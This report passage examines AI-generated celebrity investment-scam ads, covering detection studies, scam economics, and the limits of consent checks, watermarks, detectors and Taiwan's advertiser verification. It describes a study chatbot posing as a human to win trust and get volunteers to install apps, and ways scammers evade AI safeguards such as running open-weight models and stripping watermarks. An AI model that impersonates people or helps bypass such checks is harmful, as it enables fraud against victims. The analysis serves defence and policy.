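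Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought scam ads that used no celebrity, and their results give a rough idea of the first two rates. About 1 in 200 of the people the ads reached clicked, and about a third of those who clicked sent an inquiry. At that click rate, a researcher would have to show each version of an ad to about 86,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in clicks. The test would cost about $5,300 at the price of the fake Keir Starmer ads, but it would mean running a scam ad, which an ethics board would probably not allow. Large affiliates can make this comparison, and some presumably have, but no such figures have become public.

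### Can people spot a fake?

Laboratory studies have mostly tested whether people can tell fake clips from genuine ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed participants silent videos of celebrities, manipulated versions, and genuine footage of look-alikes. With no time limit, participants accepted 27 per cent of the manipulated clips as real but recognised the look-alikes 95 per cent of the time.

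Knowing the celebrity did not help participants spot fakes, and the share they accepted rose to 32 per cent for the most familiar faces. The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements, which did not differ significantly between real and manipulated clips, although they did differ for look-alikes. Many of the clips came from Celeb-DF, an older public collection of deepfakes, so newer fakes would probably fool more people.

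In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person using clips with sound. Each person judged 30 clips, some genuine and some with a fake voice, a fake face or both. Hearing participants were right 88 per cent of the time and missed about one fake in eight. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored lower, at 76 per cent, mainly because they more often mistook genuine clips for fakes. When only the voice was fake, hard-of-hearing participants caught about 90 per cent of the fakes, as hearing participants did, while deaf participants without cochlear implants caught only 41 per cent.

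Both experiments probably overstate how well viewers spot fakes, because the participants were looking for them. Pasternak and colleagues point out that nobody gets that warning in ordinary life. The chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues shows how much a warning can matter. Their participants exchanged messages for a week with a person and with a chatbot that posed as one. A few had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been software, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the chatbot.

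### Why being fooled is not the same as paying

Someone who believes the video is real has only accepted that a celebrity recommended an investment, and most people ignore genuine celebrity endorsements. To break even, the buyers of the Starmer ads needed about one lead for every 2,300 people they reached. If 27 per cent of those people believed the video was real, the buyers needed one lead from about every 600 believers. A fake that fools twice as many people could therefore bring in twice as many leads, or hardly any more, depending on who the extra believers are.

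People can also pay without being fooled at first, as Annika Gustafson did. She and Ingrid Hernvall both responded to invented news stories, a cruder method than video, so a video could hardly have made either of them more likely to pay.

AI-generated video adds a victim only when someone acts on it who would have ignored a photograph of the celebrity. Detection experiments can't show how many such people there are, because they measure what viewers believe about a clip, not what they do next.

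### Polished scam posts against crude ones

The closest experiment comes from the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's investment regulator. In the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), 2,010 Canadians each divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investments promoted on a mock social media feed. Three were legitimate and three were scams. One group of 480 saw conventional scam posts, and another of 530 saw versions enhanced with AI. Everyone received a small real payment that depended partly on how their choices performed.

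The first group invested an average of $4,361 in the scams and the second invested $5,328, or 22 per cent more. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between about $640 and $1,290, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the participants had to invest all the money. Someone who chose at random would have put $5,000 into the scams. The group with conventional posts did somewhat better than chance, and the group with AI-enhanced posts did slightly worse. AI apparently made the scams about as attractive as legitimate investments, but the experiment can't show whether AI would persuade people to invest if they could keep the money instead.

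The posts also differed in more than their use of AI. All three conventional scams contained errors in grammar or formatting. For the first, OSC used AI to correct the errors and make the text more persuasive, which a competent copywriter could have done. The second became a pitch for an AI trading algorithm, so it tested the appeal of AI as a product. Only the third resembled a synthetic endorsement. It was an AI-generated video in which a "respected industry expert" recommended a cryptocurrency, but the expert was not famous. The headline result combines the three posts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the video.

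The OSC considered it inappropriate to test deepfakes of real people and suspects that they would be more dangerous. That may be right, but the affiliates who promote these scams were already using fluent articles under stolen newspaper logos before generative AI, so the difference between their old and new material is probably smaller than the difference tested in the experiment.

The results by financial knowledge are more revealing than the average. Participants answered three factual questions about finance.

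| Correct answers | Put into conventional scams | Put into AI-enhanced scams | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | $5,104 | $5,789 | 13% |
| 1 of 3 | $5,106 | $5,589 | 9% |
| 2 of 3 | $4,151 | $5,091 | 23% |
| 3 of 3 | $3,930 | $5,379 | 37% |

The most knowledgeable people invested about $1,200 less than the least knowledgeable when they saw conventional posts, but only about $400 less when they saw AI-enhanced ones. These groups are small, and the OSC warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Still, the pattern would make sense if knowledgeable people relied on careless writing as a warning sign, because the AI-enhanced posts were more polished.

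Studies of phishing messages measure clicks more directly. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports that fully automated phishing did at least as well as messages written by human experts, at less than 5 per cent of the cost. OSC cites a 2018 experiment in which a much simpler program sent personalised phishing posts on Twitter. People clicked on them about as often as on a human's posts, but the program worked far faster. In both cases the clear gain was in cost and speed. Phishing is also an easier test than an investment ad, because people can click on a link without wanting to invest or speak to a salesperson.

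### AI as the salesperson

Gressel and colleagues tested whether software could win a stranger's trust as well as a person could. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a chatbot. Both followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

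On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent did so when the chatbot asked, and 18 per cent when the human did. The volunteers also rated the chatbot higher on a combined measure of trust, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but too small to rule out chance on ratings of how reliable each partner seemed.

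Those compliance rates mean that ten of the 22 participants installed the app the chatbot recommended and four installed the one the human recommended. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between 3 and 18 per cent of the time, depending on how many people installed both. The apps also differed: the chatbot recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the productivity tool. The evidence on trust is therefore stronger than the evidence on compliance.

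The human partners were also a weak comparison because, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, they did the work as part of their ordinary duties and lacked a real scammer's months of practice. But workers in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, which must limit the attention each victim gets, and attention seems to have been part of the chatbot's appeal. Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". The chatbot's main model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also several generations old now.

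The experiment asked volunteers to install an app, much as the agent in the celebrity scam who called himself Anthony Adams had Gustafson install a program that let him watch her screen. But Gustafson spoke to him by phone, and the experiment allowed only text. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas many leads never talk to an agent at all. Installing a free app is a much smaller decision than sending 250 dollars, let alone taking out a loan. The experiment makes it plausible that software could bring people who are already talking to an agent closer to a first deposit, but it has little bearing on the later deposits, which supply nearly all the money.

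### Operations that buy AI tools

Only the Chainalysis records that Burns Koven presented to the US Senate cover real payments to scams. In those records, operations that bought AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the rest. That gap could arise even if the tools do nothing, provided large operations are more likely to buy them. For example, 100 operations might include ten large ones that take $5 million each and 90 small ones that take $500,000 each. If six large and four small operations buy AI tools that have no effect, the buyers still average $3.2 million and the non-buyers $700,000.

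Operations that used purchased phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams, an even larger gap than for those that bought social media accounts in bulk. Professional gangs probably buy such supplies, while amateurs do not. Using AI tools was associated with 4.5 times the revenue, a far smaller gap than for either type of purchase.

Another bias works in the opposite direction and would hide some of any real effect. Chainalysis could see a purchase of AI tools only if the scammers paid in cryptocurrency, and Burns Koven notes that many pay in other ways. The comparison group therefore includes operations that use AI. The workers who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day might well have counted as having no link to AI.

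If AI increases scam revenue, it seems to do so by bringing in many more payments, not noticeably larger ones. Median daily revenue was $4,838 for operations linked to AI vendors and $518 for the rest, a ratio of 9.3. That is close to the ninefold difference in average daily transfers (35.1 against 3.89). By contrast, buyers of phishing kits took payments four times as large as other scams did, and buyers of bulk accounts took payments twice as large.

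Burns Koven concludes from the figures that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The number of transfers fits the first claim, unless selection explains it. The second doesn't follow, because calculating the share of targets who paid requires knowing how many people the scammers approached, and a blockchain records only those who paid.

The Next Web makes a similar mistake when it compares 4.5 times the revenue with nine times the activity and infers that scammers get more people to pay. The figures aren't comparable because revenue is measured over an operation's whole life and activity over a day. If they were, each transfer would have brought in half as much.

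More transfers also don't necessarily mean more victims, because one person can pay several times. The records show more transfers of the same size, which is what we would expect if AI helped agents obtain repeat deposits. Chainalysis is best placed to test this. It could follow the same operations before and after they first bought AI tools and count how many wallets paid more than once. Blockchain transactions are dated, so the data should exist.

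### When a less convincing pitch earns more

The argument so far has assumed that scammers want to convince as many people as possible. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research disputed this in a well-known paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), about emails that offer a share of some African fortune. The emails had become a joke, and because their stories were invented, scammers could easily have named a different country. Yet Herley found that 51 per cent of the emails in one online collection named Nigeria, and another 34 per cent named some other West African country.

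Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to correspond at length with everyone who replies. That work is wasted on people who write back for weeks and then realise it is a scam. An absurd story puts them off at the start. A more believable email would bring more replies, and even more victims, but Herley argues that it would earn less because the doubters would use up the scammer's time.

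The model behind this treats a scam as a sorting problem:

Expected profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

Here N is the population size, and d is the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them. G is the net gain from each of those people, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The scammer can't tell the two groups apart, so t is the share of would-be payers he pursues, and f is the share of everyone else he pursues by mistake. A looser filter raises both t and f.

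If the scammer pursues everybody, t and f both equal 1, and the scheme makes money only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). If 1 person in 100 would pay, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. As payers become rarer, the scammer has to be choosier and misses more of them. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the share of potential payers cuts the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000.

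The same rule gives the call centre's break-even point in the worked example, about 1 depositor in 30 leads. Staff, phones and offices cost about $225 per lead, and each depositor brings in about $6,700 before those costs. Existing ads produce 1 depositor in 14 leads, which is comfortably above the break-even point.

Suppose that a convincing deepfake brings in another 1,000 leads, but these people are more doubtful and only 1 in 50 deposits. The 20 new depositors bring in about $135,000, while the calls cost $225,000, so the call centre loses $90,000. If software cuts the cost of following up to $50 per lead, the call centre makes $85,000 instead. The $90,000 loss is overstated, because part of the $225 per lead pays for agents who work on people after they deposit. Even so, a more convincing endorsement is worth much more to a scammer who can also follow up cheaply.

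The affiliate, by contrast, earns about $1,000 for each depositor and pays nothing for the hours that agents waste on the phone. Those 20 new depositors are worth $20,000 to it in either case, less the cost of the ads. So affiliates have a reason to use the most convincing fake they can make, even when the call centre would be better off with a cruder one. A call centre can respond by dropping affiliates whose leads rarely deposit.

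A scam that uses a synthetic endorsement also still filters out many sceptical people. AI can make a celebrity's face and voice believable, but the celebrity still promises money for nothing. Someone who finds that promise ridiculous will usually leave, however good the video is. More doubters then drop out at the form and the first phone call.

Herley's theory has a serious gap. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley's paper counts emails sent, not emails that worked. Perhaps most of the Nigerian emails come from inexperienced scammers who use the format because it is easy and familiar but earn very little, while a few skilled scammers earn more with believable stories. The OSC experiment supports part of the theory, since crude posts put off knowledgeable people more than others. It can't show whether those people would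 have paid or just wasted a scammer's time.

In April 2023, Schneier and Raghavan predicted in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that language models would remove the need for such a filter. They argued that the work of persuading the people who reply limits a scam, and that a single scammer with a language model could run hundreds or thousands of those conversations at once. Schneier, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), expected a subtle and flexible scammer to find many more victims than one with a story about the king of Nigeria.

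In the model, C would fall towards zero, and a scammer could afford to pursue almost anyone who answered. The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues described a situation far from this, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than AI models. AI prices have been falling since, so the workers may not remain cheaper for long.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit. It found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask for a reply instead of a click, and so need follow-up. The rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, but it could have had other causes, and the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones.

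Follow-up that needed little labour would also weaken scambaiting, a defence that Herley recommends. Scambaiters are volunteers who pretend to be interested so that scammers waste time on them. In the model, a modest number of plausible decoys can do scammers disproportionate damage, because they make real victims harder to find. This works only while each decoy takes up an agent's time.

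## Can the developers of AI tools prevent the fakes?

The companies that make AI tools can act before a scam ad exists. They can check that people agreed to have their voices copied, refuse to depict real people, mark their tools' output, build software that recognises fakes, and ban customers who run scams. Nobody has published evidence that any of these measures has reduced losses to investment scams. The tests described below show only how well each measure works technically, so its effect on losses must be inferred from how easily scammers could avoid it.

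### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning service uses a recording of someone speaking to make a copy of their voice that can read any text aloud. In a consent check, the service asks the speaker to read a phrase aloud and compares this reading with the original recording. Celebrities such as Elon Musk will not read the phrase for a scam affiliate, so an effective check would stop nearly every celebrity clone made on that service.

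In a March 2025 review, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings with six products. Four did not verify the speaker's consent and only asked users to confirm, for instance by ticking a box, that they had the right to use the voice, as Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required a spoken phrase, but IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to bypass. Four of the six companies also let people create clones after giving only a name or an email address, which would make it hard to trace a fraudulent recording to its maker.

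The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a new test of one of the products that had relied on users' word. The product now asked users to read a script, but this did not establish consent, and the testers could still clone a public figure's voice. The complaint is meant to persuade regulators to act against the company and does not include the company's response.

Even if five of the six services introduced perfect checks, scammers could move to the sixth. They can also run voice-cloning software on their own computers. Pasternak and colleagues point out that this avoids a provider's ownership checks, logs and bans. Consumer Reports did not look at fraud rates, so its review can't show whether scammers used the two stricter services any less.

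Consumer Reports also wants companies to block clones of celebrities and politicians. That would help even where a consent check fails, because the service could recognise the voice without relying on the user's word. But affiliates often use local celebrities, such as Raffy Tulfo in the Philippines, so a blocklist would have to be very long, and scammers could switch to anyone it left out.

### Refusing to depict real people

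For pictures and video, a developer can train a model to refuse requests to depict real people, or use separate software to check the request, any uploaded photograph and the finished image or video. These controls depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can then remove the checks or train the model to depict someone it could not depict before.

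Civitai, a large site for sharing such models, shows how hard it is to enforce rules on likenesses after that. Users can post a "bounty", a paid request for an image or a model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 323 asked for a real person's likeness. On some of these, Civitai displayed a notice that only non-sexual, non-commercial images were allowed, with instructions for the person depicted on how to request removal.

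The notice appeared on about 270 of the 323 requests, or 84 per cent. It appeared on 85.6 per cent of the 299 non-explicit requests but only 58.3 per cent of the 24 explicit ones. The notice did not stop anyone from fulfilling a request, so these percentages measure how often it was shown, not whether it prevented fakes. In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people, but users continued to post them.

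About 62 per cent of all bounties asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an existing model, for example to produce a particular face. Once someone has shared an add-on, other people can keep using it whatever happens to the original request. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads.

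These figures provide little direct evidence about investment scams. The bounties overwhelmingly targeted women, mostly actresses, while most of the celebrities in the scam ads described earlier are men. Ghosh and colleagues also did not track how people used the finished images, so they could not measure how many reached scammers. Their study does show that a site's rules can fail to stop the supply of likenesses.

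A scammer can also invent an expert, as the Ontario Securities Commission did for its experiment. A rule against depicting real people would not block a picture of a financial adviser who does not exist.

### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can also mark AI-made files so that platforms recognise them. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, software attaches a signed record to a file, stating where it came from and how it was edited. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the file since. However, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that re-encoding a video, taking a screenshot or uploading a file to some platforms removes the record or makes it invalid. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski,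 Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications have other shortcomings.

A watermark should last longer because it is in the picture or sound itself. Software hides a code there by making changes too small to notice, and a matching program can read it. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested how well a range of watermarks survive ordinary changes to a file. PixelSeal, which they ranked best for images, kept 98.8 per cent of its code after typical compression. Some others, including every version of TrustMark, became unreadable when the testers cropped an image to half its width and height.

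PixelSeal also ranked first for video. To be ranked, a watermark had to keep at least 95 per cent of its code after one ordinary round of compression. This result is encouraging, although the test used only six short clips. *COVER* (2026), which proposes a watermark designed for compressed video, warns that compression can completely erase a code that reads perfectly in the original. Both can be true because watermarks differ a great deal.

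These tests covered everyday handling, but scammers have a reason to remove the mark, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a determined person can remove invisible watermarks of this general type. TrustMark's own detector also reported a code in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. A platform can reduce these false detections by looking for one particular code, but it has to know which code to expect.

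The larger problem is that platforms often fail to label AI-made content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such material, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

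Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 out of 105. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Labelling works better when the AI tool and the platform use the same marks. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not label some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

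The Washington Post got a worse result when it posted a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the video's signed record, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was artificial.

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, which C2PA (2026) presented as an important step towards wider adoption. But membership is weak evidence of what a company will do. Meta was already on the committee when Indicator found that the company did not seem to attach C2PA records to images and videos from its own AI site.

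The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can detect. This requirement has applied to older systems only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to see any effect on losses. It will miss many scams if criminals remove the marking from open-weight models or use tools whose makers ignore the law.

Both Indicator audits used ordinary posts, so they don't show whether platforms read the marks on paid ads, where most of these scams begin. No one has tested whether a label would stop a victim from paying. Gustafson responded to an ad even though she thought it was a hoax, so a label might not have stopped her.

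### Detecting fakes that carry no mark

A detector looks for traces that AI leaves in a video, such as fine patterns in the pixels or unnatural movement between frames. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake, but compressing the video can erase these traces.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos, compressed the way social media platforms compress them. They set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of real videos. At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1 per cent of the fakes.

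Suppose an ad network receives 100,000 video ads, 1,000 of them fake. WaveRep would catch 141 fakes and wrongly flag 990 genuine ads, so only about one flagged ad in eight would be fake. Human reviewers might not reliably tell which flagged ads are fake. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of the clips to 225 people, who were right 55 per cent of the time. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students.

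Detecting fakes could be easier for an ad network than it was in this test. Sixty per cent of the test videos had been compressed at least five times, whereas an affiliate may upload an ad directly, and the platform can examine it before compressing it again. WaveRep scored 0.93 before compression and close to 0.5 after five rounds, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test also included many scenes of crime, war and disaster, and its videos had no sound, so it did not cover a celebrity speaking in a cloned voice.

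*SynthForensics* (2026) focuses on videos of people and finds a similar weakness. On one set of videos, the best face-based detectors lost 25 to 40 points out of 100 under heavy compression. The average loss across 15 detectors ranged from 8 to 23 points, depending on the set. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none of the commercial products tested reached 90 per cent accuracy on deepfakes that people had shared on social media in 2024.

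Even a perfect AI detector would not show whether an ad was fraudulent. It would flag many lawful ads, because Meta offers advertisers AI-generated versions of their ads. A flag would be more useful alongside other evidence, such as a match with a celebrity's face or a new advertiser promoting an investment. The published tests of detectors on video did not track what happened to viewers' money.

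### Banning scammers' accounts

A developer that runs its own chatbot can see what customers ask it to do and close the accounts of those who appear to be running scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that was probably based around Poipet in Cambodia. The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent investment experts, and make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and a picture promoting a bogus investment. They also ran romance and gambling scams. OpenAI does not mention faked celebrities.

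OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. It estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. In some messages, the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. It did not know how much the network had taken in total and gave no estimate of losses prevented.

OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) that it has taken down many scam operations, including investment scams. In a case it calls "Date Bait", targeted ads on social media seem to have brought in much of the audience. Closing a ChatGPT account would not remove such ads or the advertising accounts behind them.

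Scammers who are banned from one company's AI may still have access to another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described groups that used several companies' models and added AI to their existing methods. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV. A developer has an interest in saying that its product helps criminals little, but the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed also described a tool that helped them with an existing job. This suggests that a banned group could carry on more slowly until it found a replacement.

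The information OpenAI shares may matter more than the ban. Scammers who use a chatbot to write to victims may reveal website addresses, payment instructions and sometimes the victims' identities. If banks and exchanges received those details in time, they could stop payments and count the money saved, but OpenAI has not published such a count.

### Higher costs or a return to crude fakes?

Supporters of these measures can argue that they would help even without stopping every scammer. A small affiliate may not know how to run an open-weight model, and paying someone else to do it adds expense and delay. If developers' controls made fake video more expensive again, campaigns that use hundreds of different videos would see their expenses rise most. Marks could also help a platform find all the copies of a fake once it had identified one.

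Most affiliates could manage with a handful of videos, which cost little compared with their commission. Those who found even that too expensive could go back to a photograph with invented quotations, which contains no AI-generated material for a detector to find. Livestream scammers could return to genuine old footage. Consent checks and watermarks would not affect either method.

Crude fakes might bring in less money. In the Ontario experiment, people put 18 per cent less into the conventional scam posts than into the AI-enhanced ones. Suppose, generously, that developers could force every affiliate back to older methods, and that affiliates then generated 18 per cent fewer leads for the same advertising budget. If the remaining leads were just as likely to pay, victims' losses would fall by 18 per cent. The call centre's profit would drop from $253,000 to about $166,000, which would still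 be enough to stay in business.

Affiliates would suffer more. An affiliate earns $71 per lead, so any that had been spending more than about $58 on each one would start to lose money unless the call centre raised the commission, which the call centre could afford to do.

The true effect could be smaller, because the experiment's conventional posts were cruder than a professional affiliate's. It could also be larger, if video persuades people in ways the experiment didn't capture. Either way, developers would have to close off nearly every source of convincing fakes to achieve it, including models people have already downloaded.

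## Do advertiser checks and face matching reduce scam ads and losses?

An advertising platform can stop a fake endorsement without knowing what software made it. It can check who is paying for the ad (advertiser verification) or whose face appears in it (face matching). Scammers can't avoid either check by going back to photographs with invented quotations. The best evidence comes from Taiwan, which required Meta to verify every advertiser and where police have published monthly fraud losses since August 2024.

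### What an identity check can stop

A person needs only a user account to place most ads on Facebook or Instagram, according to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, reprinted by the trade publication Carrier Management. Opening an account requires a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. If Meta hasn't checked those details, a banned scammer can sign up again. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

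Verification rejects honest advertisers who lack the right papers or don't want to send them, and it accepts scammers who use forged documents or who rent or steal an account that has already passed. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists switching accounts often and impersonating other people among the ways scammers evade detection.

The check is therefore most useful when the platform also bans quickly. Suppose a rented, verified account costs an affiliate $500. If Meta bans the account after 100 leads, the rental adds $5 to the cost of each lead, which hardly matters to someone who earns $71 per lead. If Meta bans it after ten leads, the rental adds $50, leaving $21 for the ads, the landing page and the cloaking. If Meta only charges suspected advertisers penalty bids instead of banning them, they can spread the $500 over many more leads.

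Platforms can also ask investment advertisers for a licence. According to 劉 (2024), Google began verifying advertisers worldwide in 2020 and since 2022 has allowed only firms authorised by Taiwanese regulators to advertise financial services in Taiwan. In India, Meta asks investment advertisers for their registration with the securities regulator, though exempt firms can verify their identity or business instead (Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025)).

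An affiliate can borrow someone's identity card more easily than a financial licence. But a licence rule works only if the platform recognises the ad as financial, and the ad that Annika Gustafson saw looked like a news story about a television host.

Police figures from Taiwan fit the idea that Google's stricter rule helped. In the second quarter of 2024, police asked Meta to take down 46,517 investment scam ads and Google only 1,466, according to 內政部警政署's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024). But these figures count takedown requests, not all the scam ads on each platform. Police may have searched Facebook more thoroughly, and scammers may prefer Facebook regardless of Google's rule because its ads reach people who aren't looking for an investment.

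### Matching faces

Face-matching software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from a public figure's real photographs, and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Meta Touts Detection Efforts Ahead of Anti-Scam Summit* (2025), Meta said it uses facial recognition to stop criminals who abuse images of celebrities.

Detectors that look for traces of AI do worse as fakes improve. Face matching should be less affected, since a convincing fake of Elon Musk still has to look like him. But a genuine endorsement or a film trailer would also match, so the platform still has to decide whether the ad is fraudulent.

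Face-matching software misses public figures who aren't in its database, blurred or partly covered faces, ads that use only a cloned voice, and invented experts.

A bigger database covers more public figures but produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches a face to any one public figure once in a million comparisons, about one ad in 1,000 gets a false match with 1,000 public figures in the database, and about one in 20 with 50,000. If 200 out of 100,000 ads misuse a celebrity's face, the larger database would also flag nearly 5,000 innocent ads.

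Checking only ads that already look suspicious reduces this problem. If the platform's first filter picks out 2,000 ads, including all 200 fakes, the larger database flags only about 90 innocent ones. But any fake the first filter misses never reaches the face check. The error rates in this example are invented, because Meta's statement gives none.

### How Taiwan made Meta comply

Taiwan first tried removing the ads. Between June 2023 and June 2024, police had platforms take down more than 130,000 investment scam ads, but similar ads kept appearing. In May 2024, the digital ministry opened a mailbox where public figures could report impersonation. By August, 44 had arranged to use it, and some said the problem was starting to come under control (數位發展部's *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024)).

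A 2023 law in Taiwan required social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but still didn't satisfy regulators, who in 2024 demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers. According to Meta staff, regulators said they would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

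The fines Meta has paid are much smaller. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$500,000, or about $16,000, for each of two ads that didn't disclose who had commissioned or paid for them (數位發展部 (2025)). Meta was fined NT$2.5 million in August for not removing deceptive ads within 24 hours (TVBS News' *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay* (2025)).

The ministry told Reuters that it fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. That was about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $1.9 billion a year that Meta was earning from advertising in Taiwan. Meta seems to have complied because it could have been fined a separate $180,000 for each of many thousands of ads.

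### Did scam ads fall by 96 per cent or 29 per cent?

The ministry said that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96 per cent over the past year, and the rate of ads impersonating someone by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests, scam ads immediately fell by at most 29 per cent in places that required verification.

Both figures could be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone. The ministry measured the change over a whole year, during which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a website where the public could report them, and set up partnerships to detect scams. If verification removed 29 per cent of the ads, everything else would have had to remove about 94 per cent of the rest to reach 96 per cent overall. That is a lot, but Meta's figure seems to cover scam ads of every kind, while the ministry's covers two kinds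 that Taiwan was targeting.

Another Meta analysis also suggests that verification can't account for the whole 96 per cent. Before the new rules, about 18 per cent of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules against false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that compares total amounts, advertisers who had submitted details produced a third of the problematic advertising, so blocking all the others would have removed at most two-thirds. Investment scammers may have avoided verification more than the average rule-breaker did, in which case their ads could have fallen by more.

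Reuters doesn't report how the ministry counted the ads. If the ministry relied on its scans and reports from the public, it would have missed ads that scammers had reworded or cloaked. The ministry also has an interest in showing that its law works. Meta had an interest in playing down verification, but its figure comes from internal documents, which makes it more credible than a press statement.

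Other published figures are counts of removals. In July 2026 the minister said the public reporting site had received more than a million reports, and officials and platforms had taken down over 500,000 items. The cost per takedown had fallen to about NT$111, or less than $4 (CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026)). Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026).

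The second figure looks odd next to a 96 per cent fall, but Meta may be counting ads that it blocked before anyone saw them, or other kinds of scams. Neither these removals nor the ministry's percentages measure outcomes.

### Did people in Taiwan lose less money?

Reported losses fell a lot. The table compares monthly police figures for summer 2026 with those for August 2024, as reported by 魯 (2026) in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*.

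| Type of fraud | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | −83% | −89% |
| Fake buyers who cheat sellers | −84% | −84% |
| Romance-led investment fraud | −40% | −46% |
| Fake police and prosecutors | −18% | −35% |
| Shopping scams in online posts and on one-page websites | +56% | +733% |
| All online and telephone fraud | −43% | −71% |

Daily losses to investment fraud have fallen from NT$200–300 million to about NT$30 million (roughly $1 million). This is a much larger fall in losses than this report has described so far for any other countermeasure, but it is harder to tell how much of it advertiser verification caused.

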